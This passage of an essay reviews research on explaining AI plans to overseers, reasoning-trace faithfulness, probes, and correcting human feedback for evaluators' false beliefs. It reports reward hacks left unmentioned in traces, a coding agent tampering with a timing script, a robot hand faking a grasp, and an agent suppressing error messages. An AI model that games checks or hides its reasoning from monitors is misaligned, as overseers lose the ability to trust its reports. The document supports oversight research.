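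Even in those cases, "correct" meant the answer that followed from the explanation. The robot's route was the best one, but the correct answer for a participant who had heard an incomplete explanation was only that it was possible. This is a sensible way to score how people reason from what the robot tells them, but an overseer also has to judge whether the robot is right.

The accuracy results leave out participants who didn't ask for an explanation. In theory, a participant should ask whenever her map seems to offer a better route than the robot's. Participants didn't ask in about 40% of such cases. They did ask about a third of the time when the robot chose an explicable route, which already looked best on their map.

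The scoring accounts for some of the unnecessary questions. Each request for an explanation lost a participant 5 points, while the difference between a right and a wrong answer was 70, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a right answer by just over 7 percentage points. Someone who asked about all 12 maps and judged them all correctly would still have scored 540, exactly enough for the top bonus. Despite the small penalty, people surprisingly often didn't ask when they should have. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people can't always work out the best route for themselves. They saw no clear trend over time, such as people asking less as their trust grew.

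These rates matter for any agent that waits for questions before it explains itself. Suppose half of its plans conflict with what the overseer believes. If she asks about a plan, the probability that it conflicts with her beliefs rises from 50% to only about 64%, and if she says nothing, it falls to only about 38%. An agent that took her silence to mean she understood would often be wrong.

Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. The increase was justified, since the robot never told them anything false, but someone who had come to trust it blindly would have given the same answer. In the payment-server example, this would be like running a study in which the agent's inventory file is always up to date. To test whether explanations help people catch mistakes, the researchers would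 have needed to include some explanations based on errors in the robot's own map and give participants a way to check them. The same group also surveyed people's opinions about lying to a teammate, which *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) mentions briefly, but those opinions don't show whether anyone would notice a lie.

### Wording and pictures

The formal method counts the corrections in an explanation but ignores what kind they are. In a two-page report, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) used a cargo transport task to study whether the kind matters to people. They conclude that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions to other, logically equivalent explanations.

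An agent could use this preference for effects to break ties, but it wouldn't help in the Fetch example. Both of the shortest durable explanations there include the same statement about an effect, so the preference gives the agent no reason to choose the only one from which the listener would learn that the arm must be tucked.

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) compared text explanations with explanations that combined text and pictures. Its design has one clear advantage over the map studies, because the researchers gave people specific false beliefs and then checked that people could plan with them. Participants had to work out how to deliver a package between two cities by truck and airplane. Some learned a false rule, that airplanes can fly between any two locations, when they can only use hubs. The others learned the wrong starting place for the package. Only people who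 made a valid plan from the false information went on to the next stage, where the researchers told them it contained errors and explained what they were. One group read the explanation as text, while the other also saw an animated map and a diagram of what each action required.

The researchers recruited 200 people and used results from 169, excluding 30 who failed to make a valid first plan and one who failed the attention checks.

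| | Text and pictures (86 people) | Text only (83 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.02 |
| Share who then corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time to correct it | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

Pictures slightly helped people answer questions about the explanation. The other two differences could easily be due to chance. Among participants with a background in computer science, the gap in corrected plans was wider, at 79.3% against 58.5%, but with only 70 of them it was still not statistically significant.

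More worryingly, a third of all participants, 57 of 169, failed to produce a valid plan after hearing a true explanation of their mistake. Eleven people answered at least six of the seven questions correctly and still submitted a faulty plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to typing errors and conclude that the questions are the better measure of understanding. They may be right about those eleven, but a person can also know that airplanes need hubs without seeing how that affects her plan. An overseer who can repeat the explanation but can't apply it will not judge plans well.

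### One explanation or a conversation

In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) let the listener question the explanation she receives, which she couldn't do in the experiments described so far. She asks about a decision, the agent gives an argument for it, and she can ask further questions or raise counterarguments until she has none left. The agent doesn't need to know in advance what she believes. The aim is for her to understand the decision from the agent's point of view, even if she still disagrees with it.

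The researchers tested this with a scenario in which a household robot called Roomie had lost its internet connection. They recruited 100 people online, and 97 finished. Everyone read the same introduction, which contained misleading clues, such as an app reporting that Roomie was connected and a flashing light suggesting that its internet port was in use. One group then received a single explanation, which a reconciliation program had computed on the assumption that they believed the introduction. The other group could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked. Afterwards, all participants answered four multiple-choice questions about Roomie's problems and rated their satisfaction.

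| | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| – asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| – asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

Both differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, but a gap of 2.3 questions out of four looks suspiciously large. Each question had four options, so random guessing would have averaged one correct answer. People who received the single explanation did much worse than that. They probably relied on the misleading clues, since the wrong options included "Internet port was in use" and "Roomie was connected to the internet".

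The questions covered several faults, including an expired licence, a low battery and an outdated app. A short explanation of why Roomie was offline might not cover them all, while people in the dialogue could ask about each one. The experiment may therefore show mainly that people who receive more information can answer more questions about it. A fairer test of dialogue would give the other group the same facts as plain text. But missing information can't fully explain the single-explanation group's low score. The group averaged 0.30 correct answers in total, so at most 30% of them can have correctly answered the first question, which was why Roomie had no internet connection. Either the explanation or the wording of the options must have been unclear.

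The people who asked several questions scored best, but this doesn't prove that asking helped, since the most motivated participants probably asked the most. Vasileiou and colleagues do show that a single explanation can fail badly, and that the listener's satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it worked. People who asked several questions got ten times as many answers right as people given a single explanation, yet their satisfaction was only 0.8 points higher. Vasileiou and Yeoh's study of explanations in familiar vocabulary relied entirely on ratings of this sort.

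### Order and timing

An agent with several facts to convey also has to decide what order to present them in. *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Amy, who suggests a shopping trip to her friend Monica. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. Everything Monica says is true and relevant, but because she mentions the closure last, Amy keeps planning a trip that can't work.

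The researchers first studied the order people choose when they explain. Participants guided a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake by describing the hazards one at a time. The researchers recruited 122 people and used 93 responses. A program trained on 66 of these correctly predicted the order in 23 of the other 27. In a second task, set in a damaged nuclear plant, they trained the program on 21 people's explanations. The program gave most weight to how much each new fact changed the steps of the listener's plan, and it chose orders that avoided the large back-and-forth changes that other orders caused. This suggests that people revise their plan after every statement instead of waiting for the explanation to end.

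New participants then had to find their way out of the plant after hearing about the dangers in one of three orders. With the program's order, 26 of 27 found the right route, compared with 41 of 48 who heard the dangers in random order and 8 of 12 who heard them by distance from the start. People with the program's order also reported the lowest workload on a standard NASA questionnaire, averaging 42 points, compared with 52 and 58 for the other two orders.

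The workload difference was statistically significant. The accuracy results are less convincing, since a gap as large as that between 26 of 27 and 41 of 48 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The researchers also excluded 76 of the 163 people recruited for this test because they failed a comprehension check or took more than four minutes. A confusing order may itself slow people down, so these exclusions could have hidden or created some of the effect.

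An agent can also explain its plan in parts, giving each part just before the step that would otherwise puzzle the listener. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) compared this with giving an MCE at the start. Participants supervised a simulated rover on Mars and marked each of its 30 actions as questionable or not, while solving spatial puzzles meant to keep them busy. The researchers had not told them that the rover had limited storage and memory or that it had to calibrate its camera, so several sensible actions would look odd without an explanation. The researchers also added two random actions that really were questionable, making this the only experiment described here that gave the overseer faults to find.

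Three of the five groups received explanations just in time, each from a different version of the method. The first version ensures the whole plan so far makes sense, the second covers only the next action, and the third allows for several plans being equally good. Each group started with 30 people.

| When the rover explained | People kept | Actions judged correctly | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
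| Everything at the start | 19 | 80.4% | 7.3 |
| In random pieces along the way | 19 | 74.6% | 8.8 |
| Just in time: plan so far | 20 | 85.8% | 5.3 |
| Just in time: next action | 18 | 85.2% | 5.3 |
| Just in time: several good plans | 18 | 87.2% | 4.9 |

People who heard each fact when they needed it questioned fewer sound actions and reported a lower workload. The benefit came from the timing, since people who received the same MCE in randomly divided pieces did worse than those who heard it all at the start. The three just-in-time versions did not differ significantly. Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret questioning fewer actions as a sign of trust. Questioning fewer sound actions is also useful in itself, because an overseer who questions seven actions when only two are bad wastes time and may eventually stop questioning any.

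The researchers discarded 56 of the 150 responses, more than a third, as invalid because those participants had failed to identify the two planted actions. This was a reasonable way to filter out careless workers on a crowdsourcing site. But the discarded responses are more informative about oversight than the ones they kept, because missing a bad action is the failure an overseer most needs to avoid.

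The number discarded hardly varied between groups, at 11 when the rover explained everything at the start, 11 when it explained in random pieces, and 10, 12 and 12 for the three just-in-time versions. Well-timed explanations made people better at accepting good actions, but there is no sign that they helped people catch bad ones. The planted actions were also random, and the rover did not defend them. An agent that makes a mistake will usually have a reason for it, such as an outdated inventory file, and will explain the bad action just as clearly as a good one.

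## Can the method work when the agent is a language model?

Nearly every method described so far starts from a list of the differences between $M^R$ and $M^H$. Fetch's planner can produce that list because $M^R$ is a file, and the planner chooses a plan using only that file. A language model has no such file. It may behave as if version 5 needs a new operating system, but nobody can look up whether that assumption affects its output.

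Something else has to stand in for $M^R$, such as a task model that someone writes down, the language model's reasoning trace, or a reading of its internal states. The substitute has to be accurate about what drives the agent's choices, even when the agent is wrong about the world. The outdated inventory file was wrong about the server, but it was why the agent chose version 4, so hearing about it helped the engineer check the right thing. A false account of the agent's reasons is worse, because she might check the operating system, find that it is old, and approve a plan that the agent had chosen for some other reason.

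### Writing the task model down

Planning researchers write task models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which both people and planners can read. Language models can also write PDDL. If a language model writes a PDDL file and a planner chooses the plan from it, that file is $M^R$. The planner will act on any mistakes in the file, so the methods of the earlier sections apply unchanged. If the language model chooses the actions itself, the file is only its description of the task, and the language model may act for reasons that the file leaves out.

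In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of language models as editors of task models. They took working tasks and deleted between one and four facts from the starting state, so that no plan reached the goal or a particular plan no longer worked. They then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repair the tasks. An edit was sound if it fixed the problem, and reasonable if it was also a change that could easily happen in real life. If a traveller can't reach a city, for example, a new bus service from a neighbouring city is a reasonable edit, but one from a distant city isn't. A search program has no basis for choosing between them, since both make the trip possible.

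Caglar and colleagues describe four ways to combine a language model with search:

- The language model proposes edits on its own.
- A search program collects edits that work, and the language model picks the most reasonable.
- The language model ranks possible edits, and the search program looks for a combination that works, favouring those ranked highest.
- The search program consults the language model throughout the search.

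They didn't test the last one because it would need far too many calls to the language model. These are GPT-4's results for the others:

| GPT-4's role | Tasks with no plan (564): sound / reasonable | Plans that no longer worked (563): sound / reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 399 / 136 | 493 / 264 |
| Picks from the search results | 464 / 81 | 258 / 164 |
| Ranks edits for the search | 270 / 56 | 375 / 278 |

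The figures for picking from the search results are sums of the paper's results for each kind of task, because the paper's overall totals (198 and 170 sound edits) don't match them. Caglar and colleagues say that GPT-4 did better alone than in either combination, but on the summed figures, picking from the search results gave more sound edits for tasks with no plan. Ranking edits for the search also gave slightly more reasonable edits for plans that no longer worked. A failed search returns nothing, whereas GPT-4 alone can return an edit that doesn't work, which is worse for an overseer.

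GPT-4 is now a very old language model, so the rates are out of date. I would be wary of carrying over the standard of "reasonable."

 

Knowing that a company could plausibly have replaced its operating system last month isn't enough to determine what the payment server runs, or what the agent assumed when it chose version 4. Plausibility is more useful for estimating $M^H$, because that means judging what an engineer probably believes.

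Writing a whole task model is harder than repairing one. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, had language models write all of a task's actions in PDDL from a description in English. They then gave feedback based on a correct version, such as a plan that ought to work but failed in the generated one. They scored the results by trying plans from each version in the other:

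$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct plans that work in the generated version}}{\text{all correct plans tried}} + \frac{\text{generated plans that work in the correct version}}{\text{all generated plans tried}}\right)$$

Suppose a language model describes Fetch but leaves out everything that moving requires. All the correct plans still work in its version, so the first share is 100%. If half the plans from its version skip the tuck, that half fails on the real robot. The second share is then 50%, and the score is 75%. A low second share is more dangerous than a low first share, because it means that plans that work in the generated version fail on the real robot.

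Feedback raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 54% to as much as 72%. But no combination of language model and method got a perfect score in more than 46 of 160 runs. With both kinds of feedback, GPT-5 mini produced a perfect version of each of the eight tasks at least once, though for one task it did so in only one of 20 runs. An overseer could identify that run only by comparing it with the correct version, and if she had that, she wouldn't need the generated one. There are stronger language models than the three tested, and they would probably score higher, but their output would still have to be checked against something.

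The results are much better when people supply the actions and the language model only has to write the problem file, which contains the starting state and the goal. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, compared this approach with letting language models plan directly on block-stacking problems. With 30 blocks, each of the three language models solved at most 20% of the problems when planning directly. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the problem files instead, its accuracy was 100% on problems with up to 100 blocks. That figure includes larger problems on which the planner ran out of time, where the researchers counted a plan as correct if the problem file matched the correct one.

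Qwen2.5-Coder, the weakest of the three, made errors that would matter a great deal in an explanation. In the error analysis, 64% of its outputs contained extra facts about the starting state and 57% left out part of the goal. A planner would treat an invented fact as true and give it to the overseer as a reason. If part of the goal were missing, the planner would plan for a different goal from the one requested.

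Jiang and colleagues also tried descriptions that are short in English but very long in PDDL, such as 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in one stack. For these, the language model wrote a short program that generates the PDDL file. The strongest language models lost no accuracy as the problems grew. The program should also be easier for an overseer to check, since they can compare it with the English description line by line but will not proofread tens of thousands of lines of PDDL.

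None of this helps directly when the language model itself chooses the actions, as in most coding agents. The written task model is then a set of predictions to test. If it includes "version 5 requires the new operating system", the engineer can put the agent on a test server with the new system and see whether it switches to version 5. A developer could also have a program block every action whose written preconditions don't hold. The task model would then limit the agent's actions, but it still wouldn't explain why the agent chooses them.

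### The reasoning trace

A reasoning trace may contain the sentence the engineer needs, such as "The server runs the old operating system, so version 5 won't work." The trace is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the answer.

Nobody can compare a trace with the internal process directly, so researchers look for behaviour that doesn't fit the trace. They might ask a language model whether version 4 is more secure than version 5, and separately whether version 5 is more secure than version 4. If it answers yes both times, with a plausible argument for each, it probably didn't get its answers from the arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that language models trained to think at length before answering are generally more faithful than others, but "still not entirely faithful".

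Another approach is to interfere with the trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests, which Lanham and colleagues developed.

| What the researchers do | What counts against the trace |
|---|---|
| Ask for the answer without a trace | The answer stays the same |
| Insert a mistake into the trace | The answer stays the same |
| Reword the trace, keeping its meaning | The answer changes |
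| Replace the trace with meaningless filler | The answer stays the same |

If filler improves answers as much as words do, the meaning of the words isn't what improves them. A stronger view is that a trace is just text that makes a correct answer more likely, and that people are wrong to read it as reasoning at all. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues took a more favourable view in a 2025 METR blog post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace).

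Much of this disagreement may arise because people have different tasks in mind. If a language model can answer an easy question without a trace, it can write anything in the trace and still be right. But when it can't do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results, the trace has to contain those results, even if it omits other things. *Lie to Me* makes a compatible point.

 

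According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier experiments suggest that the faithfulness of a reasoning trace depends jointly on the language model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. For reconciliation, a trace is therefore better evidence about the steps of a long derivation than about the agent's goals. An agent that cares more about finishing quickly than about security can act on that preference without writing it down.

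*Lie to Me* also describes work showing that a trace can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out key factors. Any factor missing from the trace is also missing from the list of differences, so the search for an MCE can't select it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test well suited to the engineer's needs. Researchers change the factors in the question that the trace presents as decisive, then check whether the answer changes as the trace implies. The paper suggests using the same measure in training to make traces more faithful. Training can also make traces less faithful, as Google found when it analysed one of its training runs.

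In that run, training put direct pressure on what the language model wrote in its trace, and Google checked how often the model took shortcuts without mentioning them. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way of scoring well without doing the task. In one test environment from *why do models task game*, a coding agent has to make a dashboard render in under 150 milliseconds, as measured by a script. The agent could take a shortcut by tampering with the script.

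Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released product. Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the language model's traces, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the trace was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the pressure on the trace caused the drop.

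An overseer who counted mentions of hacking would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. The traces were still worth reading, since the language model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks at the end of training, but a clean trace, one that mentions no hack, had become much weaker evidence that the solution involved none. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions involve a hack and the traces for the other 800 never mention one. At the start of training, about 22 of the 822 clean traces would come from solutions that involve a hack, or 2.7%. By the end, about 73 of 873 would, or 8.3%.

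*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function, the part of training that scores outputs. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure doesn't prove harm, and the effect may have been small. But an overseer who relies on a trace has to know how the developer trained the language model, and Anthropic itself didn't notice this error for a long time.

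Two other developments could make traces less informative. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its trace, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. OpenAI's Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). This technique lets the model do some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step text, and the more it does there, the less has to appear in the trace.

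### Reading internal states

Researchers can also try to bypass the text by examining a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces while the model works. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the model, such as whether it treats the operating system as old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites one study that aims to separate a language model's beliefs from its trace, and another that probes internal states for signs that the model knows its answer is right.

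To train a probe, researchers need examples with known labels, which are difficult to get. If they label statements as true or false, the probe may learn to detect what is true or what most people would say, and both differ from the language model's belief in the cases an overseer cares about. For the payment server, they could tell the language model in some conversations that the system is old and in others that it is new, then test the probe on conversations where the model has to work out which is true from files. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the agent uses it, they would have to change the activations and see whether the agent then picks a different version.

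Goals are harder still, because researchers would need examples of the language model pursuing goals they already knew.

A probe also detects only what someone built it to detect, so it can't list everything the agent assumes. It might work better as a check on a finished explanation. An MCE often contains only one or two statements, and testing those with probes is much more realistic than reconstructing all of $M^R$.

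### Robots that use a language model to reconcile

Existing systems avoid the central difficulty by keeping an explicit task model for the robot and using a language model to handle the conversation.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the robot or the person starts with a complete picture. The robot plans from a PDDL file. When the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't expect, a language model decides which of them lacks a fact and what the fact is. If the robot lacks it, another language model updates the robot's task model. If the person lacks it, the robot tells her the fact and asks her to repeat it in her own words.

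The process aims to make the following sum small, where $\pi^R$ and $\pi^H$ are what the robot and the human will do, $\pi^{H(R)}$ is what the human expects of the robot, $\pi^{R(H)}$ is what the robot expects of the human, and $d$ measures how far apart two courses of action are:

$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

The process ends when both distances are below a threshold. Both can be zero when the human and the robot share the same false belief, so small distances are a good target for teamwork but a poor one for catching errors.

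Moorman and colleagues list an experiment with people among their contributions, but the paper only proposes one, in which a person and a robot host a dinner party. Both would start with correct but incomplete information, so even good results wouldn't show what happens when the robot's information is wrong, for example because its inventory file is outdated.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) goes further in that direction with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. The robot has a list of the kinds of object it knows, a record of the objects it currently sees, and a PDDL description of its actions. It works out the relevant difference from the user's question instead of storing $M^H$. Someone who asks "why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently thinks that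 the robot knows about cups, sees this one and can grasp it.

A language model extracts the object and the action from the question and compares them with the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. If the robot doesn't know that kind of object, it explains this and stops.
2. If it could carry out the action right now, it tells the user so.
3. If it knows the object but doesn't see one, it explains that.
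4. If a precondition is missing, it names the precondition. Otherwise it explains that it never learned the action.

The user can then disagree, for example by replying that the microwave is open. Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned this kind of negotiation in 2017 but did not develop it. If an object is missing, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) looks for it in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If a precondition is missing, the system overwrites the robot's record with what the user said. This is reasonable when the user can see the microwave and the robot has misread it. On the payment server, however, the same rule would let a misinformed engineer replace a correct record with her own mistake.

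Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times.

| Test | Situations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that an object is not in the robot's records | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining a missing precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to find a missing object | 16 | 78.1% |

The same language model did considerably worse on all three tests without access to the robot's records, so the explanations did not come from common sense alone. Many of the failures came from odd names. The robot's file called a kitchen cabinet "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes misread this as an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 78.8% to 92.4%. Any system that translates between a task model and English could fail in the same way, producing a wrong explanation from a correct record.

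Each percentage averages verdicts from one of the researchers and from the language model that wrote the answers. The two agreed closely, but neither is an independent judge. An answer counted as correct if it matched the expected explanation. There was no user study, so the percentages don't measure whether the answers helped users make better decisions.

### A coding agent, step by step

In the payment-server case, the agent is a language model with no explicit $M^R$. Suppose it writes one down, along with its estimate of what the engineer believes. To install version 4, it first has to adapt the company's payment code, and its change will turn off a fraud check.

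| | $M^R$ as the agent writes it | $M^H$ as the agent estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system at the start | old | new |
| Fraud check at the start | on | on |
| Goal | library updated | library updated and fraud check on |
| Adapt the code (cost 1) | code ready for version 4, fraud check off | code ready for version 4 |
| Install version 4 (cost 1) | requires adapted code | requires adapted code |
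| Install version 5 (cost 1) | requires the new operating system | no requirement |
| Replace the operating system (cost 5) | operating system becomes new | operating system becomes new |
| Cheapest plan | adapt the code, install version 4: cost 2 | install version 5: cost 1 |

There are four differences:

1. The server runs the old operating system.
2. Version 5 requires the new one.
3. Adapting the code turns off the fraud check.
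4. Keeping the fraud check on is not part of the goal.

The MCE consists of statements 1 and 2. If the engineer hears only one of them, version 5 still looks possible at a cost of 1. With both, the engineer can see that version 5 would cost 6, because someone would have to replace the operating system first. The agent's plan costs 2, so the engineer approves it without hearing about the fraud check.

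If she later reads the code and discovers statement 3, the plan no longer makes sense to her, since she thinks the agent is supposed to keep the check on. The MME has to ensure that the plan still makes sense after that discovery, so it consists of statements 1, 2 and 4. It still doesn't mention that the check will go off, but an engineer who hears that keeping the check on is not part of the goal will probably ask why the agent mentioned this.

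That warning depends on the agent having listed statement 3 in the first place. If it leaves the side effect out of $M^R$, nothing on the list can upset the plan once she has heard statements 1 and 2, and the MME shrinks to those two. Here is what each step rests on:

| Step | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs the old operating system | an inventory file the agent read | unverified until she checks the server |
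| Version 5 requires the new one | the agent's reading of the release notes | unverified until someone tries it on a test machine |
| Adapting the code turns off the fraud check | the agent's summary of its own change | unverified until she runs the fraud tests |
| The agent's only goal is to update the library | the agent's description of itself | unverified, with no direct check |
| The costs of the actions | the agent's estimates | unverified |
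| What the engineer believes | the agent's guess | unverified until it asks her |
| The list of differences is complete | the agent's word | unverified |
| Statements 1 and 2 are the MCE | a search of the two written task models | verified, if the rows above are right |
| The agent chose version 4 for these reasons | the agent's word | unverified, unless a planner chose the plan |

The engineer can verify the first two rows, which make up the entire MCE, in an afternoon. She would then know that the explanation is true, but not whether it is the agent's reason or whether it includes everything she would want to know.

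To test the reason, she can run the agent on a copy of the server that has the new operating system. According to $M^R$, it should now install version 5. If it still installs version 4, the written task model gives the wrong reason for that choice. If it switches, she can test the goal by adding a second way to adapt the code, which has a cost of 2 and leaves the fraud check on. An agent whose only goal is to update the library will keep using the lower-cost way whenever it has to install version 4. An agent that uses the higher-cost way either cares about the fraud check or has noticed the test.

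## Can human feedback be corrected for the evaluator's false beliefs?

Model reconciliation corrects the engineer's beliefs before she judges the agent's plan. A developer could instead leave the engineer's beliefs unchanged and correct her judgment afterwards. If she rejects version 4 because she wrongly thinks version 5 would run, a training process could learn that she dislikes security holes without learning that version 5 is the right choice for the payment server. Expectation alignment interprets a developer's reward function in a similar way, but this approach would interpret a person's rating of a system's behaviour.

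Researchers first tried this correction on demonstrations. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a program that infers users' false beliefs about the effects of their actions, then uses those beliefs to work out what they were trying to do. In simulated tests, the program learned accurate rewards from misguided demonstrations, whereas the standard method, which assumes that users understand the world correctly, did not.

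Ratings depend on what raters believe as well as what they want. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Suppose one rater thinks a robot never slips, so she prefers the short route along a ledge. Another knows that the robot is clumsy and prefers a longer route that avoids the ledge. Both want the robot to arrive undamaged, but a developer who sees only their ratings would conclude that they want different things.

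### The robot hand

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) turns the idea into a general theory. One of its examples comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). OpenAI trained a robot to grasp an object by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera.

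The theory describes a behaviour by its features, which are the things about it that the evaluator might care about. Each feature has a strength, a number for how far it is present. Let $\lambda(x)$ be the list of true strengths for behaviour $x$, and let $\varepsilon(o)$ be the list of strengths the evaluator believes in after observing $o$, such as a video clip. The weights $w$ are how much she values each feature, and the developer doesn't know them. The behaviour then has two values, each an inner product with the same weights:

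$$G(x) = \langle \lambda(x), w \rangle = \sum_i \lambda_i(x)\,w_i \qquad\qquad G^H(o) = \langle \varepsilon(o), w \rangle = \sum_i \varepsilon_i(o)\,w_i$$

$G$ is the behaviour's true value to the evaluator, and $G^H$ is the value she thinks it has. Her feedback depends on $G^H$, but the developer wants to train the system on $G$. Ordinary training treats the two as equal, so it fits $G^H$ and can teach a system to mislead its raters.

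Two features are enough to describe the robot hand example, "ball grasped" and "hand in front of ball". The hand is hovering in front of the ball without grasping it, so the true feature strengths are $(0, 1)$. The camera angle makes the evaluator believe they are $(1, 0)$, and she gives a rating of 1.

Ordinary training attributes the evaluator's rating to what happened. It solves $0 \cdot w_1 + 1 \cdot w_2 = 1$, which gives $w_2 = 1$ and rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. The corrected method attributes the rating to what she thought had happened. It solves $1 \cdot w_1 + 0 \cdot w_2 = 1$, which gives $w_1 = 1$ and rewards grasping.

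That is better, but the rating contains no information about $w_2$, the true value of hovering. A developer who guesses that $w_2$ is 2 would train the robot to favor hovering even more strongly than before.

A second observation determines $w_2$. Suppose the evaluator sees the same behaviour from the side, where the space between hand and ball is obvious. Her belief is now $(0, 1)$ and she rates the behaviour 0, so $w_2 = 0$.

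| | Value of hovering | Value of a real grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading of the first rating | 1 | unknown |
| Corrected reading of the first rating | unknown | 1 |
| Corrected reading of both ratings | 0 | 1 |

The second rating can come from an unclear view, or even from a false belief. If the evaluator watched a real grasp, mistook it for hovering and rated it 0, the developer would still learn that $w_2 = 0$. This works as long as her beliefs vary enough to separate the features and the developer knows what they were.

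In 2017, OpenAI solved the problem more simply by adding thick white lines to the video so that evaluators could judge depth. This corrected the evaluators' beliefs, which is closer to reconciliation. Where such a fix exists, it is probably the better choice. Correcting the feedback instead is more attractive when nobody can give the evaluator a clear view of everything, because the resulting weights apply to every behaviour made up of the same features, including behaviours that no evaluator saw properly.

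### What the ratings leave open

With many behaviours, it is easier to stack these lists into two matrices. Let $\Lambda$ have one row of true strengths for each behaviour, and let $E$ have one row of believed strengths for each observation. The evaluator's ratings are then $Ew$ and the true values are $\Lambda w$. Suppose the developer finds some weights $w'$ that reproduce every rating. The difference $v = w' - w$ satisfies $Ev = 0$, but the values the developer infers may still be wrong by $\Lambda v$. Lang and Forré call the set of these possible errors the ambiguity:

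$$\{\Lambda v : Ev = 0\}$$

A belief model consists of the features and their true and believed strengths. It is complete if the ambiguity contains only zero. Theorem 2.11 shows that the ratings determine the value of every behaviour when the belief model is complete, and otherwise determine the values only up to the ambiguity. After the first rating of the robot hand, $v$ could be $(0, t)$ for any number $t$, so the value of hovering could be wrong by any amount, while the value of a real grasp was already certain.

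Completeness doesn't require the developer to find every weight. If a robot always lifts a ball that it has grasped, and the evaluator always believes that it does, the developer needs only the combined weight of grasping and lifting. A developer who already knows that nobody cares where the hand is can also set $w_2 = 0$ without a second rating.

Most training uses comparisons instead of ratings. Under the usual assumption, the evaluator prefers what she saw in $o$ to what she saw in $o'$ with probability

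$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G^H(o) - G^H(o'))}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta = 1$, she would choose the apparent grasp over obvious hovering about 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, a developer can recover all the believed values except for a constant added to every one of them, and that constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

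*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner to this theory, showed that more data doesn't remove the ambiguity. In its model, the evaluator has beliefs about whole sequences of events, whereas the later theory uses features. In one example, an agent installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed anything. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A reward function can fit all her choices perfectly and still give the agent an enormous reward for suppressing errors.

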